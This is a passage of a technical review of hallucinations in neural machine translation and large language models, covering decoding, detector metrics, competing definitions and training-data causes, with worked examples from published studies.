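# Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation and Large Language Models: Definitions, Causes and Detection

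## How translation and language models write text, and how detectors are scored

In research on machine translation and large language models, a hallucination is output containing content that the source text, the context or the facts do not support. Such output is often grammatical and fluent, which is a large part of the problem. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) found an example in a German-to-English system they had trained themselves. The German sentence "Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen" is about moving into the rooms, opening the windows onto the view, breathing deeply and marvelling. The system translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." It gave exactly the same translation for a sentence about mobile phones that can do nearly everything except laundry and vacuuming, and began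 with the same sentence when translating a description of a two-person van with a shower.

A reader who sees only the English translation has no reason to doubt it. The evidence that it is wrong is in the German source or in the numbers the system computed while translating. Researchers have built detectors that use each kind of evidence, but the numbers need some explanation first.

### Tokens, probabilities and search

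Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in the system of Guerreiro and colleagues had about 32,000 entries. The model then writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far. If $x$ is the source and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at the single steps:

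$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is all the output tokens before position $k$. An output of three tokens with step probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. This product shrinks quickly as sentences get longer, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn it into a sum.

The factorisation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any sequence. The model learns to estimate each factor during training, when developers adjust its parameters to make the log-probability of the human translations in the training data as high as possible. Each factor depends on the earlier output as well as the source, so once a translation has begun with "The staff were", "very friendly" may be a likely continuation whatever the German source means.

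Once the model has assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, a rule has to choose among them. The simplest rule takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss more probable sequences. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, while another first token has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. The first sequence has probability 0.18 and the second 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations. At each step it extends all of them with every possible next token, scores the results and keeps the best few. Stap (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, gives four to ten as the usual number; Guerreiro and colleagues kept five.

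Beam search looks for the most probable translation, which is not always the best one, although probability and quality are related. It favours short outputs because each additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the length. Stap also describes a "beam search curse", in which widening the beam past a certain point often makes translations worse, even though the search covers more possibilities.

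Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so one prompt can lead to several different texts, whereas beam search normally returns the same text each time. Some translation systems now use this variety. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, sample a pool of candidate translations for each piece of source text and have language models vote between pairs of candidates.

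### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

The German-English system is a Transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested on translation. An encoder processes the source, and a decoder writes the output. Each has six layers, and each layer computes a new vector, a list of 512 numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's hidden states. Together, the 512 numbers represent what the network has computed about the token and its surroundings up to that layer, though no single number has a predefined meaning.

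Tokens exchange information through attention. For the token it is working on, the model computes a query vector; for each token it can draw on, it computes a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with every key, converts the results into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key vector, the whole operation is

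$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the function that produces the weights. In the encoder, every source token can draw on every other source token. The decoder has two kinds of attention. Its self-attention covers only the output written so far. Its cross-attention takes the query from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, and so spreads a set of weights over the source tokens at each step of writing. While the decoder is producing "windows", one would hope to find much of the weight on "Fenster". Cross-attention is also the only route by which the German reaches the decoder, which explains why researchers looked there early for signs of hallucination. Each layer runs eight such operations, called heads, in parallel. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination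 Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, average over the heads of the last decoder layer, which leaves one weight for each pair of output token and source token.

After the last layer, one more linear transformation and another softmax turn the decoder's final vector into the next-token probabilities of the factorisation above.

Most large language models have no encoder. The instruction, the German sentence and the English answer form a single sequence, and the model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. The factorisation stays the same, except that $x$ is now the earlier part of the sequence. As Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, an encoder-decoder has separate attention modules for source-to-source, output-to-output and output-to-source relations, while a decoder-only model handles all of them in one self-attention module.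 This is awkward for someone building a detector, because there is no cross-attention to inspect and attention to the source is in the same weights as attention to the instruction and to the answer so far. Both designs have token probabilities and hidden states, though on very different scales. The German-English system has about 77 million parameters, while the largest decoder-only model that Zhang and colleagues trained has roughly 8 billion, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer.

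The training data also differ. A dedicated translation model learns from sentences paired with their translations, while a language model learns to continue all kinds of text. Stap attributes a language model's ability to translate before any special tuning to bilingual passages that happen to occur in that text.

Translation is partway through a move from encoder-decoder to decoder-only models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) still calls the encoder-decoder standard for translation, but notes that decoder-only models are increasingly used instead. In the yearly WMT translation contest, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) placed the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 second and fourth for English to Swedish. Research on detecting hallucinated translations still relies heavily on encoder-decoder models. Both Guerreiro papers and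 *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) base their main results on the same small German-English Transformer.

### Fluency and adequacy

Evaluators of machine translation have long judged fluency and adequacy separately. Fluency is whether the output is well formed in its own language, and adequacy is how much of the source's meaning it conveys. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is perfectly fluent but conveys none of the German source's meaning. A reader can judge its fluency from the English alone but must also understand the German to judge its adequacy, and people mostly use machine translation because they cannot read the source.

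*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) calls fluent but wrong translations "misleading" and reports a survey of how they affect trust. The 89 participants rated their trust in five machine translations, and after each one they saw a human translation of the same passage. The fourth machine translation was good for some participants, clumsy for others and misleading for the rest. Clumsy English affected trust much more than wrong meaning did, even though participants could by then see that the meaning was wrong. The survey was a pilot and compared the three kinds of translation on only one passage.

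In a larger experiment, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice translation errors. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, they showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations. Visitors rated each translation, then picked which of two pictures matched the message. In one item, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". Visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every type, those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed wrong meanings, and those with none noticed neither. When an error was relevant to the choice of picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often, but the type of error had no significant effect on how confident people felt.

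Only 36 of the visitors reported good Spanish, and the errors were small and had been constructed by the researchers for the purpose. A reader who expects a text about mobile phones may well find a mention of friendly staff odd, but probably nobody would in a hotel brochure, where the sentence about rooms and windows would belong.

### Detectors and their scores

In their optimal-transport paper, Guerreiro and colleagues define a detector as a function $s$ that scores each output and a threshold $\tau$. The detector flags an output as a hallucination if $s > \tau$. If low scores suggest a hallucination, as with the probability a model assigned to its own output, it flags outputs with $s < \tau$ instead. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues set the threshold so that each detector flagged about the worst-scoring 0.4% of a large collection of translations. A sample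 of 10,000 gave nearly the same thresholds.

Dale and colleagues sort detectors by where the score comes from. An internal detector uses only signals from the model that wrote the text, such as its token probabilities, attention weights or hidden states. An external detector uses another model or outside evidence. Internal signals take little extra computation, since many are by-products of writing the text, but they require access to the inside of the model, which someone using a chatbot through a web page generally lacks. External detectors work on the finished text, but the other model can be large. CometKiwi, which estimates translation quality, has over 565 million parameters, about seven times as many as the translation system whose output it was checking. Researchers also score outputs against a reference, a correct human translation. Dale and colleagues call such methods oracles and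 use them only for analysis, because no reference is available in live use.

To score a detector, people first label a set of outputs by hand. Suppose they check 100 outputs and find 10 hallucinations. The table gives invented results for one detector at two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Hallucinations missed | 2 | 1 |
| Other outputs flagged | 8 | 21 |
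| Other outputs passed | 82 | 69 |
| Precision | 50% | 30% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations. It is 8 of 16 at the strict threshold and 9 of 30 at the loose one. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it drops sharply if either is low. The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 90 times out of 100.

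All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. As the threshold moves from strictest to loosest, the curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of non-hallucinated outputs that the detector flags. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated output. With 10 hallucinations and 90 other outputs there are 900 such pairs, and if the hallucination has the more suspicious score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage.

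AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would choose, so it is of little use for judging how many false alarms a user will get at the one threshold they use. Many papers therefore fix the recall and report a measure of false alarms at that level. Precision at 90% recall is the precision when the threshold is loose enough to catch nine in ten hallucinations. In the table, it is 30%. The optimal-transport paper reports the false positive rate at the same recall, which in the table is 21 of 90, or 23%.

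Precision and false positive rate can make the same result look quite different. LaBSE is an external model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages. Dale and colleagues tested it on the same 3,415 translations as Guerreiro and colleagues did in their optimal-transport paper, and both found an AUROC of 0.917. At 90% recall, one paper reports a precision of 25.9% and the other a false positive rate of 26.9%, but both figures describe the same alarms. Dale and colleagues counted 323 hallucinations in the set, so 90% recall means about 291 correct alarms, and a false positive rate of 26.9% on the other 3,092 translations means about 832 false ones. A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 therefore raised nearly three false alarms for every hallucination it caught. Some of those false alarms will have been on the 1,044 translations with lesser errors, which a user might still want flagged.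 However, the researchers had picked these translations because they looked suspect. Hallucinations are far rarer than one in ten in ordinary output, so the same false positive rate would mean a much lower precision there.

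## What counts as a hallucination

A detector's precision and recall depend on which outputs people have labelled as hallucinations, and people do not always agree. Dale and colleagues counted 323 hallucinations in the German-English set. Guerreiro and colleagues, who had collected those translations and had professional translators label them, reported 294. Both papers report 1,367 faulty translations in total, so 29 of them seem to be hallucinations in one paper and lesser errors in the other. This difference is small, and the two groups' definitions are nearly the same. Other definitions differ much more, and some lead to opposite verdicts on the same sentence.

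### Definitions for translation

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018, usually cited in later papers as Lee et al.), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They looked for cases in which a small change to the input drastically changed the output. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a slightly modified version of this test. A program translates a sentence and scores the result against a reference translation using a form of BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 9%, the program adds a common word to the start of the source sentence and translates it again. If the two translations score below 1% against each other, the sentence counts as a hallucination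 under perturbation.

The test is cheap because it needs no human judges, but it finds fragile translations rather than bad ones. For example, the German-English system translated a sentence about rooms and windows as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". This output shares almost no words with the human translation, so the program would drop the sentence at the first comparison and not count it as a hallucination.

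Raunak and colleagues also recognise natural hallucinations, which are severely inadequate translations of unaltered input. These can be detached, meaning fluent but completely inadequate, or oscillatory, meaning inadequate and containing a repeated sequence of words. In their examples, the translation of a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections included "blood alone moves the wheel of history". A sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became a rambling one about the United States that contained "has been in" three times. Raunak and colleagues left out translations that are merely too short and translations that copy the source, although Agarwal and colleagues had discussed both as hallucinations.

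"Completely inadequate" is too strict a criterion for many of the hallucinations Guerreiro and colleagues found. Their system translated a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." The translation gets Stockholm right but little else. They call such output "strongly detached" and reserve "fully detached" for cases like the friendly staff example. Of their 294 hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory, so requiring fluent hallucinations to be wholly unrelated to the source would exclude nearly a third of the total.

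They do not count omissions or wrong names and dates as hallucinations. They acknowledge that a wrong name can do serious damage, but they see it as a failed attempt to translate part of the source, which is different from producing text detached from the source. They also had some evidence for this distinction, since several detectors usually flagged the same hallucination, whereas most lesser errors set off only one.

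Other papers have not kept to that distinction. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala-to-English translation, follows the taxonomy of Guerreiro and colleagues but classifies swapped names and altered numbers as "strongly detached". The same detector could therefore do well on strongly detached hallucinations in one paper and badly in the other.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, a collection of labelled translations in 18 language directions, moved the decision from the sentence to the word. They define hallucinations as translations containing information completely unrelated to the input. To separate these from mistranslations, annotators compared a doubtful word in the translation with the words of the source and answered three questions:

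1. Do the source word and the translated word belong to the same general category of meaning?
2. Is there a semantic connection between them?
3. Can the annotator come up with a reasonable theory of how one led to the other?

The word is hallucinated only if the answer to all three questions is no. The number of hallucinated words determines the severity. One or two make a word-level hallucination, and three or more make a partial one. In a full hallucination, every word is hallucinated except perhaps one or two.

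One of their examples is an English sentence about an ice hockey player who had two goals and two assists in Washington's win over the Atlanta Thrashers. The Chinese translation means roughly that he won two awards at a competition in Atlanta, but did not receive any award. The annotators marked only the second half as hallucinated. "Two awards" is badly wrong, but a system might have derived it from "two goals", whereas nothing in the source explains the claim that he received none. The third question leaves much to the annotator's judgment, since someone with enough imagination can find an explanation for almost any word.

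### Faithfulness and factuality

A translation can be checked for hallucinations almost entirely against its source. Summaries are harder to judge because they can add something true that is not in the article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They counted a summary as hallucinated if the article did not support every part of it, and they divided the unsupported parts into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the article. For example, a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the article. One summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article did not give the year.

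The journalist who wrote the original summary had also added the year 2016, so by this definition the journalist hallucinated too. Maynez and colleagues accept that consequence and argue that hallucinations are acceptable if they are factually correct and improve the summary. But the systems hallucinated in more than 70% of summaries, mostly extrinsically, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

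*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts the distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with the given source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. It treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, and its general definition covers content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The survey keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but changes their meaning. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. Maynez and colleagues classify "former London mayor" as intrinsic, but it looks extrinsic under the survey's wording because the article about Goldsmith did not say whether Khan had ever been mayor.

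The survey's translation examples start from a Chinese sentence about a man called Mike going to a bookshop on Thursday. In the intrinsic hallucination, the man is called Jerry and does not go. Guerreiro and colleagues would treat the wrong name and the wrong negation as ordinary errors. Under the first HalOmi question, "Jerry" is a mistranslation because Jerry and Mike are both men's names. In the extrinsic example, Mike goes "happily" and "with his friend". The HalOmi rule would probably count those words as hallucinations, but the sentence is much too close to its source to be strongly detached.

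Language models often answer questions without being given a source text, so their answers can be compared only with the world or the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their definition is close to Merriam-Webster's, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023): "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm."

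In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) consider the whole category too broad and focus on confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The three birthdays would also qualify. A common misconception that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time would not, and neither would a consistent failure of reasoning. This restriction suits a detector that compares repeated answers, because such a detector cannot find consistent errors.

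Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tried to unify the competing schemes. They call a hallucination intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the input and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and they treat factuality separately. Suppose someone asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model trained on text up to September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since the Paris Games had taken place by then, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Now suppose the user supplies a document claiming that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were according to the document. If the model answers Paris, that is an intrinsic hallucination, because the answer contradicts the document even though the Games did take place in Paris.

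The Tokyo answer is a plausible falsehood, so Kalai and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. They also mention a rival definition, under which a hallucination is output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, and note that their mathematical result covers both. It does so because they assume training data without errors. Real training data contains mistakes and goes out of date, so the two definitions classify some outputs differently.

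I find it hard to see how anyone outside a developer could apply the training-data criterion directly, given that few developers publish their data.

Bang and colleagues work around the problem by assuming that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models and asking about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Some researchers have adopted their scheme. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes three of its four test sets from their benchmark, HalluLens. But Brunello (2026) still reviews several incompatible taxonomies in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* and concludes that nobody has a quantitative definition.

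### Whether a hallucination has to be fluent

Raunak and colleagues allow natural hallucinations to be "fluent or otherwise", but require detached hallucinations to be fluent. The survey by Ji and colleagues explicitly counts nonsense as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues exclude nonsense, mainly because the best language models rarely produce any.

Dale and colleagues discarded translations that annotators had marked as incomprehensible, meaning garbled or in another language. Their first reason is that readers can see that such text is bad, so it does not mislead them. Their second is that a program can recognise it without looking at the source, whereas a translation counts as a hallucination only in relation to its source.

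The trust survey by Martindale and Carpuat offers some support for the first reason. The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though only until the next good one. The misleading translation lowered it by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. But the researchers did not check whether participants had understood the human translation that followed, so some may never have noticed the mistake. Fluent errors of this kind were uncommon even in 2016, when they made up 434 of the 43,911 translated segments from the WMT contest.

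Oscillatory output fits this argument poorly because few readers would trust a sentence like "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia", an example from Guerreiro and colleagues. Such output is rare in HalOmi because the researchers prevented their translation system from repeating any sequence of four tokens. Results on HalOmi are therefore weak evidence about long loops.

### When language models translate

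A language model asked to translate a text can instead answer it, refuse to translate it or comment on it, whereas a dedicated translation system can only translate, however badly. Brunello gives an example from a taxonomy by Huang and colleagues, who divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. A user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies in English that it is Paris. The reply is fluent and true, but Huang and colleagues class it as a faithfulness hallucination because the model did not follow the instruction.

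*Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this taxonomy to translation and counts any unfaithful output as a hallucination, including text in the wrong language, empty output and refusals. Using a language model as judge, it found that the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT hallucinated in 19% of translations from English to Chinese and 42% from English to Arabic. These rates can't be compared with those in earlier papers, because Dale and colleagues would have discarded a translation in the wrong language, and Raunak and colleagues did not count copies of the source.

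Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, came to the problem from commercial translation. They work at Language Weaver, where the company's quality-estimation models sometimes rated a translation as good when people had rated it only adequate. Human translators confirmed that the models were missing additions. Vasileva and Sim prefer the broader word "overgeneration" and use four categories:

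- Oscillatory overgenerations repeat words to an extreme, such as the Italian "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times over.
- Detached overgenerations may be fluent, but all or nearly all of their content is missing from the source. Refusals belong here. So do comments, as when a model asked to put "1/3" into Japanese explained that a fraction needs no translation.
- Partially detached overgenerations contain a translation along with chunks of other material, for instance an opening such as "Translation into Italian:".
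- Minimally detached overgenerations are fluent and largely correct, with a couple of plausible words that are not in the source.

Vasileva and Sim consider minimally detached hallucinations the hardest to detect. In their example, the English source describes the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a grave threat to peace. The Dutch translation replaces "its" with "van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea"). Everything else is accurate, so a reader of the Dutch would have no reason to question the name. They note that the addition could be politically sensitive.

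Some additions are part of good translation. A human translator may spell out an acronym or explain a term that foreign readers will not know, and Vasileva and Sim found language models doing the same. Whether such an addition is helpful or a fabrication depends on whether it is correct and whether the client wanted it, and the wording may look the same in either case.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) had already reported a change in the type of hallucination. The paper, as quoted by Vasileva and Sim, describes the hallucinations of language models as mostly off-target translations, overgeneration and failed attempts to translate. Oscillatory hallucinations, the older type, still occur, however. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), they made up between 60% and 80% of a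 language model's hallucinated translations.

### One translation under eleven definitions

The table applies the definitions to the Dutch sentence with North Korea in it. Only Vasileva and Sim have judged this sentence themselves. The other verdicts follow from the published wording of the definitions, and several authors wrote theirs for other tasks.

| Definition | Is it a hallucination? | Reason |
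|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Cannot tell | The test needs a second translation, from an altered source |
| Raunak and colleagues | No | The translation is not severely inadequate |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | No | Nearly all of it matches the source |
| Dale and colleagues | Depends on the annotator | "Its" may explain the name; if not, the hallucination is word-level |
| Maynez and colleagues | Yes, extrinsic | The sentence does not support the name, though it may be acceptable if true |
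| Ji and colleagues | Yes, extrinsic | The source neither supports nor contradicts the name |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes, intrinsic | The input does not support the name |
| Kalai and colleagues | Cannot tell | It is false only if "its" refers to another country |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Cannot tell | It must be wrong and must also vary between samples |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, if the judge finds it unfaithful | Any unfaithful translation counts |
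| Vasileva and Sim | Yes, minimally detached | The model added a plausible name |

Bang and colleagues say they are aligning their categories with the survey by Ji and colleagues, but they classify anything the input fails to support as intrinsic, including additions that do not contradict it. Ji and colleagues call such additions extrinsic.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "its". The translator has merely made a reference explicit if an earlier sentence in the document names North Korea, but the Dutch is badly wrong if that sentence names Iran. Kalai and colleagues call this kind of difficulty latent context, and their framework excludes errors that depend on information outside the prompt and response. A detector that sees one sentence at a time has the same limitation.

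"The staff were very friendly and helpful" is much easier to classify. Guerreiro and colleagues would class it as fully detached, it is a full hallucination under the HalOmi rule, and it is unfaithful to its source on any reading. Research on hallucinations in translation began with such cases, but a detector that finds them reliably may still miss a single added name.

### Objections to the word

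In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model that writes a false date perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience" but still use the word. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, much as hallucinated text looks real to its reader. They also trace the term to computer vision, where it was originally a positive term for filling in missing detail in an image.

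Another objection is that the metaphor encourages people to think of software as human. Farquhar and colleagues agree that it should be used with care, but argue that the word is widely used because it describes something important.

"Confabulation" is the usual alternative, but its meaning is no more settled. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for arbitrary answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly uses it for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that conflict across repeated attempts. Vasileva and Sim use it for any fabricated content, whether or not the model would repeat it. It is also a clinical term for false memories that a patient sincerely believes, so it invites the same comparison with a human mind.

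## Why models produce fluent text that nothing supports

Once a translation begins with "Do not drive or use", the next word is likely to be "machines", whatever the source means. The output can therefore stay grammatical even when the source barely influences it.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English system on medical texts and gave it a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth. The system wrote "Do not drive or use machines," in which only "do not" came from the German.

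To find out how a system could prefer such a sentence, they compared the probability it gave to each word of the correct translations with the probability it gave to each word of unrelated sentences of equal length from the medical test set. The correct translations had a clear advantage only in the first few words. After that, the system rated correct and unrelated words as about equally probable. A wrong sentence therefore loses some probability relative to the correct one in its opening words, but little or none in the rest.

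The comparison slightly favored the unrelated sentences, because they were medical English and the correct translations were not. The pattern was similar on medical input, but the correct openings had a much bigger lead, so the search was less likely to keep a hallucination.

Suppose the right opening word of a translation is 50 times as probable as a wrong one. If all later words are equally probable, the right sentence stays 50 times as probable at any length. But if each later word of the wrong sentence is 20% more probable than its counterpart, the wrong sentence overtakes the right one after 22 more words. Beam search is more likely to keep the wrong opening long enough for that to happen when the beam is wide. In Wang and Sennrich's tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, 27% of translations were hallucinations when the search kept one candidate, 33% when it kept four and 39% when it kept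 fifty.

### Exposure bias

During ordinary training, a system learns to predict each word of a human translation from the words before it. In use, it predicts each word from those it has already produced, some of which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A system that has never had to continue from a mistake may rely too much on what it has just written and carry the mistake forward.

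Wang and Sennrich expected the problem to be worst under domain shift, when the text being translated differs from the training text. Two German speakers judged the translations and classed about a third as hallucinations when the source came from computing, law, the Koran or subtitles, but only 1% to 2% when it was medical.

The researchers then continued training with a method that avoids exposure bias, called minimum risk training. The system produces several candidate translations of a source sentence $x$, and training lowers their expected error:

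$$R = \sum_{\tilde{y} \in S(x)} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of four candidates, and $\tilde{P}$ is the system's probability for each, rescaled so the four add up to one. The error $\Delta$ is one minus the candidate's BLEU score against the human translation $y$. The system now learns from sentences it generated, including bad ones.

With minimum risk training, hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 33% to 26% in one version of the system and from 35% to 29% in another. Both reductions were statistically significant, but around four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. Minimum risk training also scores whole sentences, while ordinary training scores single words, so reducing exposure bias may not explain all of the improvement. Wang and Sennrich say only that exposure bias is "partially to blame".

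### Memorised sentences and faulty training pairs

Raunak and colleagues looked for causes in the training data. They began with hallucinations that can occur when a word is added to the input sentence, and suspected that the sentences vulnerable to this were those the system had memorised.

To measure memorisation, they trained ten systems, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs in a German-English collection. For each pair $i$ they then compared the systems that had trained on it with those that had not:

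$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[\text{chrF}_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{chrF}_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

The chrF score measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the reference. A high value of $\text{mem}(i)$ means that systems translate the sentence well only if it was in their training data. The sentence "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the training data translates as "gobble" repeated four times, had one of the highest values, 0.94.

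The researchers added each of 30 common words to the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one added word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. Of the 3,000 combinations of word and sentence in each group, 431 caused hallucinations in the memorised group and 1 in the random group. When the researchers measured memorisation with BLEU instead of chrF, 42 memorised sentences and 2 random ones produced hallucinations. With the crudest measure, which counts only exact matches with the reference, the numbers were 8 and 4.

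The test slightly favours this result because a sentence can count only if its original translation resembles the reference, and the researchers had chosen the memorised sentences for that resemblance. But the random sentences also came from the training data, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them failed this condition.

Raunak and colleagues link the finding to Vitaly Feldman's theory that memorising a rare example can help a model with others of the same kind. If he is right, a system that memorised less would be less fragile but might translate unusual sentences worse.

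For hallucinations on unaltered input, they tested a simpler explanation, that the system had learned from wrong translations. They added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, roughly 12% of the new total, in four patterns. Then they had each system translate the same 21 sentences and counted the hallucinations by hand.

| Mismatched pairs added | German to English | English to German |
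|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory | 3 hallucinations, none oscillatory |
| 21 targets, each repeated 1,000 times with different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of a training target | 2 hallucinations, both copies |
| 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with different targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 10 oscillatory hallucinations |
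| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong targets reproduced | All 21 wrong targets reproduced |

One German test sentence means that this is an unpleasant situation we want to avoid in future, and the system trained on clean data translated it correctly. The system trained on data with repeated targets wrote "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." The one trained on repeated sources with changing targets wrote a rambling sentence ending in "the world has been in the past", and the one trained on repeated wrong pairs wrote "that is what she said."

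Raunak and colleagues suggest that a source with a thousand different translations makes the decoder unstable, while a target with a thousand different sources pushes the encoder to represent unrelated sentences alike. They did not test this explanation, but they did show that the mismatched pairs caused the hallucinations, since nothing else in the training data differed. They used one small collection of text and one system for each pattern and direction, so the exact counts mean little.

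A developer could easily miss the damage, because on the ordinary test set each of these systems scored within half a BLEU point of the system trained on clean data.

Exact copying explains few of the hallucinations in the German-English system of Guerreiro and colleagues, who added no noise. Of the 44 different fully detached outputs they found, only 4 were exact copies of a training reference. The others may still be near-copies or mixtures of common phrases, which a search for exact copies would miss.

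Faulty translations can also spread from one system to the next, because developers often train new systems on the output of old ones. In a technique called distillation, a system translates its own training sentences and a new system learns from the result. Raunak and colleagues used a program to count likely hallucinations, which were translations very unlike their source that also repeated phrases or appeared for several different sources. The program found 41 in the original data, 120 in the clean system's translations, and 688 in those by the system with repeated targets. They also had the noisy systems translate a million English sentences into German as new training pairs, and the system with repeated targets produced 7,280 likely hallucinations. The program missed many oscillatory translations, so these counts are too low for some of the systems.

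### Why clean data would not be enough

Kalai and colleagues prove that removing every false statement from the training data would not be enough to prevent hallucinations in a language model that has just finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. They show that producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid.

The set of plausible texts $\mathcal{X}$ consists of valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat{p}$. The model's error rate, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that it writes an error.

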